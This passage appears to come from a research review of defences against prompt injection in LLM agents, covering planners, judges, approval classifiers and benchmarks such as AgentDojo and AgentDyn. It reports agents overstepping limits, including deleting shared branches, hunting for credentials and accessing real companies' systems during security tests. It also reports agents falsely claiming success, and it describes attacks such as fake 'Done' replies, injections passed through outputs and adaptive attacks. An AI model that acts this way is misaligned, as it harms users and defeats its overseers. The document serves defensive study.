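| Kaer with free text | 74.3% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 76.3% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% | 34.3% | 80.4% | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% | 78.6% | 47.8% | 84.3% | 50.1% |

Comparing Kaer with the free-text version isolates the effect of the fixed list. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the list reduced successful attacks from 199 to 63 and completed trials from 52 to 45. On Terra, Kaer completed four more trials than the free-text version. With only 14 different tasks, such small differences in completed trials may be noise.

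Kaer was clearly better than ControlValve on the two GPT models, but not on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it had the lowest utility of any system tested and stopped only ten more attacks than ControlValve. Magentic-One completed the most tasks with every model, but between 49.9% and 65.0% of attacks against it succeeded.

### What Kaer could not repair or stop

Kaer completed the same eight of the 14 tasks on both GPT models and rarely completed the other six. Most of those six needed a fact an agent discovered during the run, such as where data was stored. An agent can report "information not found", but nothing on the list lets it add "try the investors' page". The free-text version and Magentic-One completed these tasks because their planners could read the name of the location.

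Other failures never reached the planner, because replanning starts only when an agent or the gateway reports a failure, and Kaer does not check an agent's claim of success. In one task, the user wanted a summary of a month's complaints, which were split between a mailbox and a database. The first plan did not cover every source, so the summary was incomplete even though every agent reported success. This was a larger problem with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agents often reported success after producing incomplete lists or leaving a build broken.

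A malicious agent can exploit the same gap by doing nothing and answering "Done". On GPT-5.6 Sol, this attack succeeded against Kaer in 34% of attempts and never against Magentic-One. Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply, which makes it vulnerable to injected instructions but also lets it notice when work is missing.

Harmful text can also reach an agent through another agent's ordinary output. The file agent reports success and puts an instruction in its result, the orchestrator passes the result to the next agent as planned, and that agent obeys. The database is locked even though the plan has not changed and the planner has read nothing. This attack succeeded in 20% of attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks of this kind were more common on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where agents followed such instructions more often. Kaer's threat model excludes harm that travels through outputs, but a user would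 hardly care how the harm happened.

Mallick and colleagues therefore added a model that compares each reported success with the subtask's instruction. When this model rejects an output, it can send the planner only conditions from the same fixed list, so an agent that fools the model gains no new way to influence the plan. They tested it against a malicious agent that always claimed success. Security rose from 86.6% to 96.8% on Sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% on Terra. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, successful attacks fell to about a sixth, and the trials completed without an attack rose from 29 to 38 of 70, the same as ControlValve. Most of the attacks that still worked relied on the planner giving a rejected subtask to the agent the attacker wanted, which was also the sensible way to repair the plan.

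### Other narrow channels

Kaer's list describes only failures. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a quarantined model send the planner information about the data itself, but only as numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed set, not as free text.

One of their three test cases is a shopping agent. The quarantined model turns each customer review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Each review can therefore pass on only 121 possible pairs of scores, or about 6.9 bits of information. The planner receives the median scores, so a single hostile review has little influence.

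Their bug-fixing agent deals with a problem much like the failing unit tests. The quarantined model reads a bug report that anyone could have written, then passes on the type of bug, the likely difficulty, and a list of suspicious places in the code. It identifies each place by file number and line numbers, and trusted software looks up the file name in a list it made before the run. A model that has seen only this information writes three possible repair plans. Another model, which has read the report, picks one and returns only its number.

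Jacob and colleagues found that the injections never succeeded in any of the three cases, including one where the agent arranges meetings by email. This result excludes attacks that supply false information. A false bug report can still send the agent to the wrong line of code, and a dishonest reviewer can still rate a bad product ten out of ten.

With file numbers, a planner can learn a location without reading text, which Kaer's list doesn't allow. But this works only if a trusted list already contains the location, so an agent could choose the right file among thousands but couldn't name the electrician's new portal.

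A long enough whole number can encode any text, although the planner would have to decode it before it could act as an instruction. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists for this reason. *Trident* goes further and shows the planner only answers drawn from a finite set of values, counting each answer against an influence budget, β. An answer with k possible values uses log₂ k bits, so asking whether an email contains an invoice uses one bit, and asking which of three known vendors sent it uses log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If untrusted data could have affected whether a call succeeded, telling the planner the outcome uses one bit of a separate feedback budget, σ.

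With the user's decisions and the models' random choices held fixed, an attacker can select among at most

2^(β+σ)

different courses of action, where a course of action covers every call and reply that the planner sees. If both budgets are zero, there is only one, as with a straight-line plan. If they total 20 bits, there are up to 1,048,576. The developers proved the bound in Lean. In their main tests, however, they set the budgets high enough that they never ran out, so the completion rates don't show how well Trident works under a tight limit.

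Limiting the number of possible outcomes does not limit how much harm one of them can do. A yes-or-no answer to "Does the electrician now want payment through the portal?" could divert the whole 240 euros, so Trident also checks each call against its policies. Under a rule that allows payments only to accounts already on file, it would block the portal payment without asking the user. That stops the fraud, but if the electrician really has changed how she collects payments, her bill stays unpaid until an administrator updates the record.

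## Asking a model or a person about an undeclared step

Until an administrator updates the electrician's record, no rule covers whether paying through a portal still counts as paying her bill. To continue the task, the system can ask a model or the user to decide, and researchers have begun to measure how often each gets such decisions wrong.

### When a rule cannot decide

Xiang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose agent needs a learned model for at least some of its security decisions. When an agent proposes a replacement for the withdrawn billing address, for example, a program can't easily tell whether the new address serves the user's request or introduces a risky source of data. They compare this to recognising a cat in a photograph. A programmer can define an edge as a difference between neighbouring pixels, but defining a cat that way is so difficult that people train models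 to recognise cats instead.

A judge that reads an attacker's text may follow instructions in it, so Xiang and colleagues set two conditions. The judge should see a structured record, such as the steps so far and the proposed change to the plan, but never the raw email or web page. It should also decide only one narrow question, such as whether the user's task justifies the change. They prefer an ordinary rule to a judge wherever a rule is enough.

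They accept that this gives no guarantee. They point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails but still don't obey an obviously malicious instruction in an unrelated social media post. They aim to make crude attacks fail and other attacks harder to carry out.

Like DRIFT's judge, a judge that saw only such a record couldn't tell whether the electrician or a fraudster had written about the portal. Hiding the email also hides clues, such as a misspelt company name, that a careful reader might notice.

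### Two proposals for model judges

The first proposal from Xiang and colleagues separates recognising an instruction from deciding to follow it. The model repeats every instruction it intends to follow. The surrounding system then traces each one, for example by looking for the same words in the user's request and in the outside text, and applies one of three policies:

| Policy | Effect on "Please pay through our new portal" |
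| --- | --- |
| Follow no outside instructions | The system blocks it |
| Follow them with approval | The user decides |
| Interrupt the user as little as possible | The system rejects it if the agent had predicted that the email would contain no instructions; otherwise a judge reviews it as a proposed addition to a structured list of tasks |

Xiang and colleagues expect that training a model to state which instructions it is about to follow will be easier than training it to ignore all malicious ones. An attacker could add "do not reveal these instructions", but that is itself an instruction, and the system can trace it if the model repeats it. Matching words may fail if the model paraphrases.

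Tracing an instruction to the message it came from also lets a system discard other information in that message. Without tracing, a model might ignore the stranger's request to forward ten emails but still use the account number in the same message. Predicting whether a source should contain instructions is less useful for bills, because every bill asks for payment.

In the second proposal, a model writes a small program to check the result of each step. Suppose a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue from its website. The program could accept only a number from the revenue cell of the right table and record where on the page it came from. An injected sentence elsewhere on the page would have no effect. For the electrician's bill, the program could require a correctly formed account number from the box marked "payment details". A forged bill would pass that check. Also, a model that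 writes the program before seeing the bill has to guess the bill's layout.

Xiang and colleagues have not tested either proposal in experiments. The closest evidence comes from systems that restrict a judge's input in similar ways, including DRIFT and an approval system that Anthropic built for its coding agent.

### Task Shield and the user's stated goal

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed asking of every tool call whether it serves a goal the user has stated. A model extracts the user's tasks, t₁ to tₙ, from the request. It then scores each call e from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each task, and adds up the scores:

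C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

Task Shield blocks the call if the total is zero, then sends the agent an explanation and a reminder of the user's tasks so it can try again. It applies the same test to the agent's messages and to any instructions in tool results, but it passes suspicious results on to the agent with a warning.

Using scores allows for steps that nobody mentioned. If the user asks the agent to share the project budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score, because the search may or may not find the file. But a call is blocked only if its total score is zero, so one that contributes very little can also pass.

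Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, running each case once. Their percentages for the strongest of three attacks correspond to these counts:

| Model | Successful attacks, of 629: no defence | Task Shield | Tasks completed without an attack, of 97: no defence | Task Shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 300 | 13 | 67 | 71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 171 | 14 | 66 | 66 |

These are good results for a defence that needs no plan and no handwritten policy. Nine of the 13 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o were in the banking suite, perhaps because an injected payment can closely resemble one the user wanted.

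However, the model behind Task Shield reads tool results to find instructions in them, which breaks the first of Xiang and colleagues' conditions. So an attacker could write an injection that targets the shield as well as the agent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Task Shield is susceptible to adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence, but they tested it on fixed attacks.

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against injections that a model repeatedly rewrote, guided only by whether earlier attempts had succeeded. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of these adaptive attacks got through. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, and of those only Progent withstood the adaptive ones.

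Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action, as in "do whatever this email says". They note that Task Shield implicitly relies on the user to specify a goal, but with such a request, whoever wrote the email specifies it. The electrician's bill is an intermediate case, because the user names the payment but the bill supplies the details.

### What people approve

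A system can ask the user instead, but users approve nearly every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of requests to run a command or change a file in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a rate of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. For better evidence, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions. The published totals give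 this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful over a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

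The study may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers worked in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is very large, and the decline during a session supports Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' warning about overloaded users.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode follows fixed rules for easy cases, such as letting the agent read files and edit those inside its project without further checks. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. This comes close to Xiang and colleagues' first condition, although a tool call may itself contain text that the agent copied from a web page.

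Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. When the inputs included the results and explanations, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine without tool results whether the agent looked it up or made it up. It would have the same difficulty with the electrician's account number.

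The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which errs towards blocking, examines each action, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic measured these errors:

| Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked a harmless call, in 10,000 calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed an overeager action, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
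| Missed a data leak, in 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the step as dangerous but wrongly classed it as part of the task the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code), but that request did not authorise overwriting the project's history.

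The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases, and these actions were harder to judge than the clearly dangerous commands in the study of testers. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, the strengthened classifier missed 7% of them, compared with 12% before the changes.

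Another test, by Trajectory Labs, is less informative about the classifier because the Claude models it tested resisted nearly all of the attacks even without auto mode. None of the 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on, and only 0.09% succeeded on average with it off.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without circumventing the block, so a false alarm usually leads to a retry instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user, which limits how long a compromised agent can keep trying.

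### Asking at the start or in the middle

An agent can ask some questions before the task begins. If a user asks for a summary of "all urgent emails", the agent could ask whether "urgent" means a deadline within 24 hours or a particular label. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a perfect model would need to ask. They suggest that the agent ask such questions at the start and learn from the answers, as a new human assistant asks many questions at first and fewer later.

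Other questions arise only during the work. In another of their examples, a developer asks an agent to investigate a reported bug and propose a fix. The report includes a command that downloads and runs a script, supposedly to reproduce the bug. Running the script seems relevant to the task but could give an attacker the developer's passwords. The developer can't judge that script in advance, but could set a rule at the start that the agent needs approval before running any code from the internet.

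Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they noticed a danger. The phone-permission studies support asking close to the action, when the user can see the details. A system can partly combine the two by clarifying what the request means at the start and interrupting later only for a step outside what the user has approved. Kaer's requests for consent to a new capability work this way.

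Asking also creates a new way for an attacker to reach the agent. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, removed one necessary detail, such as a recipient or a date, from each of a set of AgentDojo requests, so that the agent had to ask for it. They paired the tasks with attackers' goals to make 728 cases. In one condition, the agent had the full request and met the injection in an ordinary tool result. In another, it asked its question through a special tool, and the injection arrived with the answer:

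| Model | Attacks that succeeded in an ordinary tool result | Attacks that succeeded in the answer to a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 resisted nearly all the attacks in both conditions.

The increase comes mainly from the injection arriving in the answer to the agent's question, rather than from the asking itself. When Sehwag and colleagues put the injection in an ordinary tool result after the agent had asked its question, the Gemini models became slightly more vulnerable, GPT-5.4 hardly changed, and DeepSeek V3.2 and the Qwen3 models became less vulnerable. An agent tends to treat everything in an answer it requested as part of the task, and it often completes both the user's task and the attacker's.

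To exploit this, an attacker has to get text into the answer. That might be possible if the agent asks in a shared chat channel, or if the user pastes in part of an email. Filtering suspicious text reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Flash only from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the available tools reduced it to 23.9%. A stricter interface could accept only a choice from a fixed list, so that the answer couldn't contain an attacker's instruction. For instance, if the agent asks which of two saved electricians to pay, the user would press one of two buttons.

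### Steps an agent adds by itself

An agent can also exceed its task even when nobody has injected instructions. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning unused versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete the branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent got a login error and began searching for other credentials.

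Fixing a plan in advance would stop an agent from improvising a search for credentials. It might not save the branches, because the planner could misread "old branches" in the same way.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers more serious cases. In four incidents during security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. Anthropic found that the models took harmful steps only to complete the assigned exercise and had no wider goal of their own.

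Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that stating the scope would have helped. Stronger hints that its surroundings were real made little difference to what Claude Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

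Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode's classifiers would have blocked two. Another set of monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. This supports auto mode's practice of hiding the agent's explanations from the judge, even when there is no outside attacker.

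Microsoft has drafted a rule for how an agent should act in such situations. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that on 14 September 2026 the company published a draft code limiting how its in-house models behave. A model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

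Under such a rule, an agent that may pay only accounts on file would report that it could not pay the electrician through her portal, and would not look for another way to send the money. The rule works only as well as the model has been trained to follow it, so a separate checker would still be useful. It also assumes that somebody has stated a restriction. In the security tests, the prompts never specified which systems were off limits, so a model could have attacked a real company without believing it was working around a restriction.

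## How many tasks can be declared in advance

An agent that must stop whenever its task needs an undeclared step is practical only if most tasks don't need one. Researchers have reached very different conclusions about how many do. Piet and colleagues sorted the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and found none that required replanning. Li and colleagues thought existing benchmarks had far too few tasks that require replanning, so they built AgentDyn, in which all 60 tasks do. CaMeL, which commits to a whole program in advance, completed none of them.

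The two groups studied different tasks, assumed different tools and meant different things by replanning.

### Sorting the WebArena tasks

For each task, Piet and colleagues asked whether somebody could write a program beforehand, using only the user's request and a description of the website's operations. They called a task "safe" if the program needs no language model while it runs. It is "safe with influence" if a quarantined model must interpret some data but the program stays fixed. It is "replan-needed" if the steps depend on instructions that the agent can discover only during the run, as when a user asks the agent to read their emails and complete every action item.

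| Site | Tasks | Safe | Safe with influence | Replan-needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software development | 204 | 185 | 19 | 0 |
| Shop | 192 | 154 | 38 | 0 |
| Shop administration | 184 | 151 | 33 | 0 |
| Forum | 129 | 106 | 23 | 0 |
| Map | 128 | 101 | 27 | 0 |
| Encyclopedia | 23 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| All | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) | 0 |

Adding the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a basket is safe, because a program can filter by price and sort by rating. Finding the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots needs a model, because sellers describe their products in different ways. Deleting negative reviews also needs a model. The program can delete each review the model judges negative, so the planner doesn't have to know how many there will be.

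Six people labelled the tasks. One person labelled each site's tasks alone, then all six reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by discussion. This method doesn't measure how often two people working separately would have agreed. Nobody ran an agent on the tasks, so a label is a judgment that a suitable program could exist, and a model might still fail to write it.

For example, a program that searches for "COVID location tracker" finds nothing, because the project's description lacks the word "tracker". The task still counts as compatible with a fixed program, because somebody could have included a second, shorter search in the program.

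Baya's completion rate of 77.8% gives some idea of the difference between a program that could exist and one that a model actually writes. The labels imply that about 16% of tasks on the four sites Chow and colleagues used need a model to interpret data, but only 2% of Baya's programs called one. Part of this second difference may arise because Chow and colleagues had removed vague tasks. In other cases, the programs probably matched words where the annotators had expected a judgment about meaning.

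The result also depends heavily on Piet and colleagues' assumption that every site has a complete and trusted interface, whether or not one exists today. The forum's own interface supports only about 43 of its 129 tasks, yet all 129 count as compatible. Piet and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound and conclude that missing interfaces are the main obstacle. Without a complete interface, plans can grow as large as CaMeL-NOVA's, which averaged about 40 branches.

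WebArena also has no mailbox, so the 860 tasks could not have included a request to do whatever one's emails say, which is the paper's example of a task that needs replanning.

### Six tasks or twenty

AgentDojo does have a mailbox, but papers differ on how many of its tasks can be declared in advance. Li and colleagues write that only 6 of its 97 tasks require dynamic planning. They don't list the six or explain how they counted them, but these are probably the six that DRIFT's developers had singled out because the request doesn't state the real task. *Trident*, following Costa and colleagues, counts 20 "data-dependent" tasks.

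Costa and colleagues define the term precisely. Let D be the set of states that the agent's data might be in, such as all the possible contents of an inbox. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete the task when the data is in state d. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

A task is data-dependent if no single sequence of tool calls, with one final answer, works whatever the data turns out to be.

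One AgentDojo user asks the agent to check a Paris hotel's reviews and book a room if the hotel's rating is above 4. No fixed sequence of actions is right for every rating, so the task is data-dependent. But a program with one branch can do it, so it needs no replanning by the WebArena criteria.

If the definition is read literally, paying the electrician's bill is also data-dependent, because a different account number means a different payment. The count of 20 must leave out many tasks like this, because Ma and colleagues found 36 tasks in three of AgentDojo's four suites in which the user names the action but leaves some detail to outside data.

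### What AgentDyn asks of an agent

Li and colleagues wrote AgentDyn's tasks by hand, 20 each for shopping, managing GitHub projects and daily life. All three suites include email. In one shopping task, the user asks the agent to change their password to "NewPassword". The shop can then email a one-time code, which the agent must fetch and enter. In a daily-life task, the user asks the agent to get an electricity bill from a website and pay it, following the instructions in the bill. This task is very similar to the example of the electrician who sends her customers to a portal.

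The tasks are also longer than those in earlier benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Average tools available | Average calls per task | Average applications per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

Length alone makes tasks harder. Under attack and with no defence, GPT-4o completed 100% of the AgentDyn tasks that needed two calls, but 23.6% of those that needed more than ten. A defence may therefore do worse on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo because of the length of the tasks, the number of tools, or the need to replan, and the total scores don't separate these causes.

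Their percentages correspond to these counts of completed tasks, with no attack present. The last column is for GPT-4o under attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o, of 60 | GPT-5.1, of 60 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, of 60 | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32 | 37 | 43 | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 33 | 34 | 41 | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4.2% |
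| Progent | 4 | 9 | 10 | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 18 | 1 | 17 | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Spotlighting marks outside text with delimiters but doesn't restrict what the agent can do, so it prevents few tasks and few attacks. Tool Filter is the simplest declaration in the table. Before the agent starts, it uses the user's request to choose a list of tools, and the agent can't use any others. Li and colleagues found that it usually left out tools that seemed irrelevant at first but were needed later. For example, a list made for changing a password might well omit the tool for reading email.

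Replanning does not easily explain some of the other results. DRIFT completed 18 tasks with GPT-4o but only one with GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-4o without a defence. With Qwen3-235B, DRIFT completed 22 tasks and the undefended agent only 14. A limit on what a plan can express should not vary this much between models. The results probably depend a good deal on how well each model follows DRIFT's prompts.

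Li and colleagues also told every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask when they met something like a one-time code. This made the tests easier to run, but it ruled out asking the user to approve an undeclared step, which is an obvious way to deal with one. In ordinary use, the shop would email the code to the user, who could approve its use.

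### CaMeL's zero

CaMeL failed in all 720 attempts, 60 tasks with each of 12 models. Li and colleagues attribute this to its static program, which can't adapt to open-ended tasks. But one of the tasks is to tell the user how much they spent on shopping today, which sounds like something a fixed program could do. The failure of every attempt suggests that something else went wrong too.

CaMeL's policies may partly explain its score of zero on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues, three of whom also worked on AgentDyn, cite that score without disputing it, but they left CaMeL out of their own tests on the benchmark because it "requires extensive suite-specific policies". Li and colleagues say only that they used each defence's official code or trained model, and they don't mention writing policies for the new suites. CaMeL's planner also relies on descriptions of what the tools return, so missing descriptions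 could have been another problem.

The benchmark in *Trident*, ReplanInject, is a better test of the static program because the policies that CaMeL's developers wrote for AgentDojo still apply. Its tasks are new, but it reuses AgentDojo's tools. With no attack present, CaMeL completed 7.4% of these tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AgentDojo, it completed 42.3% and 46.4%.

ReplanInject's 45 tasks divide according to how much the request leaves to the data:

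| What the data decides | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the plan | 2 |
| A condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed | 22 |
| Which actions to take, and how many | 18 |
| Everything, as in "do what this email says" | 3 |

A program with branches could in principle handle the first 24. CaMeL completed only three or four, so its planner either didn't write the necessary branches or was blocked by the policies. The policies could well be the cause, because 21 of the 45 tasks involve banking and CaMeL's transfer rule rejects any payee the user didn't supply. Running CaMeL on the same tasks with its policies switched off would help separate the two causes.

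Results on AgentDojo's 20 data-dependent tasks are consistent with this. Under attack, CaMeL and FIDES completed between 13.7% and 21.9% of them without user approvals, while Trident completed between 52.7% and 64.4%. CaMeL completed about half of all AgentDojo tasks under attack. Agents clearly complete far fewer data-dependent tasks when everything must be decided in advance, but AgentDyn's zero probably exaggerates the drop.

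### How much the user leaves open

Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by what the user's request specifies, without considering whether a program could carry them out. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one given in the request. In a "param-open" task, the user names the action but leaves a detail to outside data, such as paying the bill in a named file. In an "action-open" task, outside data determines the action, such as when the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

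| Benchmark | Fully specified | Details open | Action open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, three suites | 17 | 36 | 4 |
| AgentDyn | 18 | 30 | 12 |

The electrician's bill belongs to the middle group, which is the largest in both benchmarks.

Only 12 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks leave the action open, although all 60 are supposed to require replanning. In the other 48, the user has named the action, so the need to replan must come from the shop, the website or the bank. For example, a task to change a password is fully specified by this standard, but the agent still has to find a code that the user never mentioned.

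Some labels are debatable, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They class a request to read a web page as action-open, although the user specified the action. Another request is to change a password if any transaction looks suspicious. They class its details as open, although the user supplied the new password and left open only whether to change it.

Vaguer requests went with more successful attacks. Against undefended agents on AgentDojo, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in these shares of cases:

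| Model | Fully specified | Details open | Action open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 63.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2% | 54.6% | 83.3% |

The last column covers only 24 attack cases per model, from four tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted nearly all the attacks even without a defence, so its results can't show much about the three groups.

AgentDyn provides a larger sample, with 165, 281 and 114 attack cases in the three groups. These are the success rates of attacks adapted to each defence:

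| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: fully specified | Details open | Action open | Gemini 2.5 Flash: fully specified | Details open | Action open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.1% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| Spotlighting | 21.8% | 65.8% | 79.8% | 24.2% | 65.8% | 59.6% |
| DataFilter | 15.8% | 39.9% | 58.8% | 14.5% | 39.9% | 39.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.5% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 3.6% | 17.4% | 17.5% |
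| ProtectAI | 5.5% | 21.7% | 32.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 23.7% |
| Progent | 7.9% | 14.2% | 15.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| DRIFT | 1.8% | 8.5% | 14.0% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| ROPE | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |

DataFilter, PIGuard and ProtectAI all try to remove injected instructions from outside text. They can miss an injection written as ordinary content, which is enough to mislead the agent when the user has let the action depend on the data. Attacks generally succeeded more often when the action was left open, but against Gemini without a defence they succeeded more often when only the details were open.

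The groups differ partly because their tasks are spread differently across the suites. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini without a defence succeeded in 90.5% of daily-life cases but only about 40% of cases in the other two suites. Half the action-open tasks are in the daily-life suite, compared with 3 of the 18 fully specified ones. If every task had its suite's average rate, the three groups would have had attack success rates of about 51%, 61% and 68%. The actual rates were 26.1%, 69.4% and 81.6%, so the mix of suites accounts for less than half of the gap. Within the daily-life suite, there was no clear difference between the groups.

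Progent and DRIFT keep the rates fairly low in every group. Ma and colleagues explain that on many action-open tasks these defences allow only read-only tools, so an injected payment fails however the attacker words it. A payment the user wanted would also fail. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, the agent completed 4 of the 60 tasks under Progent and 11 under DRIFT, compared with 28 when undefended.

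ROPE, a defence by several of the same researchers, did much better. It tracks where each sensitive argument came from, without writing a plan, and blocks a call if the value came from outside content instead of the user. With GPT-4o-mini, the defended agent completed 26 tasks, two fewer than the undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 15, compared with 22. If those results hold up elsewhere, a rule about sources can still work when something unexpected would make a fixed list of steps fail.

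ReplanInject also shows how hard it is to let the data decide which actions an agent takes, as happens in 18 of its 45 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every approval granted, Trident completed 64.4% of runs under attack and FIDES completed 75.2%. On the 27 tasks where the data doesn't decide the actions, they completed 89.5% and 88.6%, which implies only about 27% and 55% on the other 18. FIDES asked for approval about twice per run on those 18 tasks. Across the four models tested with Trident, 148 of the 175 successful attacks came from tasks of this kind, where an attacker's request looks like one more item for the agent to deal with.

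### The same task with different tools

Whether a task needs replanning also depends on the documentation the planner has for its tools. If the shop's documentation mentions the one-time code, the planner can write a program in advance that requests the password change, fetches the newest message from the shop, has a quarantined model extract the code, and submits it. If the documentation doesn't mention the code, the same user request requires replanning after the attempt to change the password fails.

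The same applies to AgentDyn's bank, which requires a code when a transfer exceeds $500, and to its GitHub tool, which may reject an upload until the agent has downloaded other people's changes. With good documentation, an agent could probably plan many of the 48 tasks with a named action, although none of these studies tested that. Documentation would not help when the user asks the agent to read Taylor's email and do what he wants, or with Xiang and colleagues' failing unit tests, where each repair can change what fails next.

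Researchers can also disagree about whether a task requires replanning, even when the tools are the same. *SecPO* (2026), which describes a way to train models to resist injections, gives an AgentDyn task as an example of replanning. The user asks the agent to check the rating of shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy different running shoes for no more than $100. The shoes were rated 3.2, so the agent bought a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. A program could do this with one condition, a price filter and a comparison of ratings. Apart from the condition, the task is much like choosing headphones under $200, which the WebArena annotators called safe.

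Applying the different definitions to four requests from AgentDojo and AgentDyn gives:

| Request | Could someone write the program in advance? | Does the data change which actions are right? | What does the user leave open? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay the bill in a named file | Yes, with a model to read the bill | Only the payment's details | Details |
| Replace the shoes if their rating is low | Yes | Yes | Details |
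| Change the password, where the shop emails a code | Yes, if the planner knows about the code | Only the code to enter | Nothing |
| Do what Taylor's email asks | No | Yes | The action |

Only Taylor's request resists every attempt to write the steps beforehand. The others are hard or easy depending on the interface and the planner.

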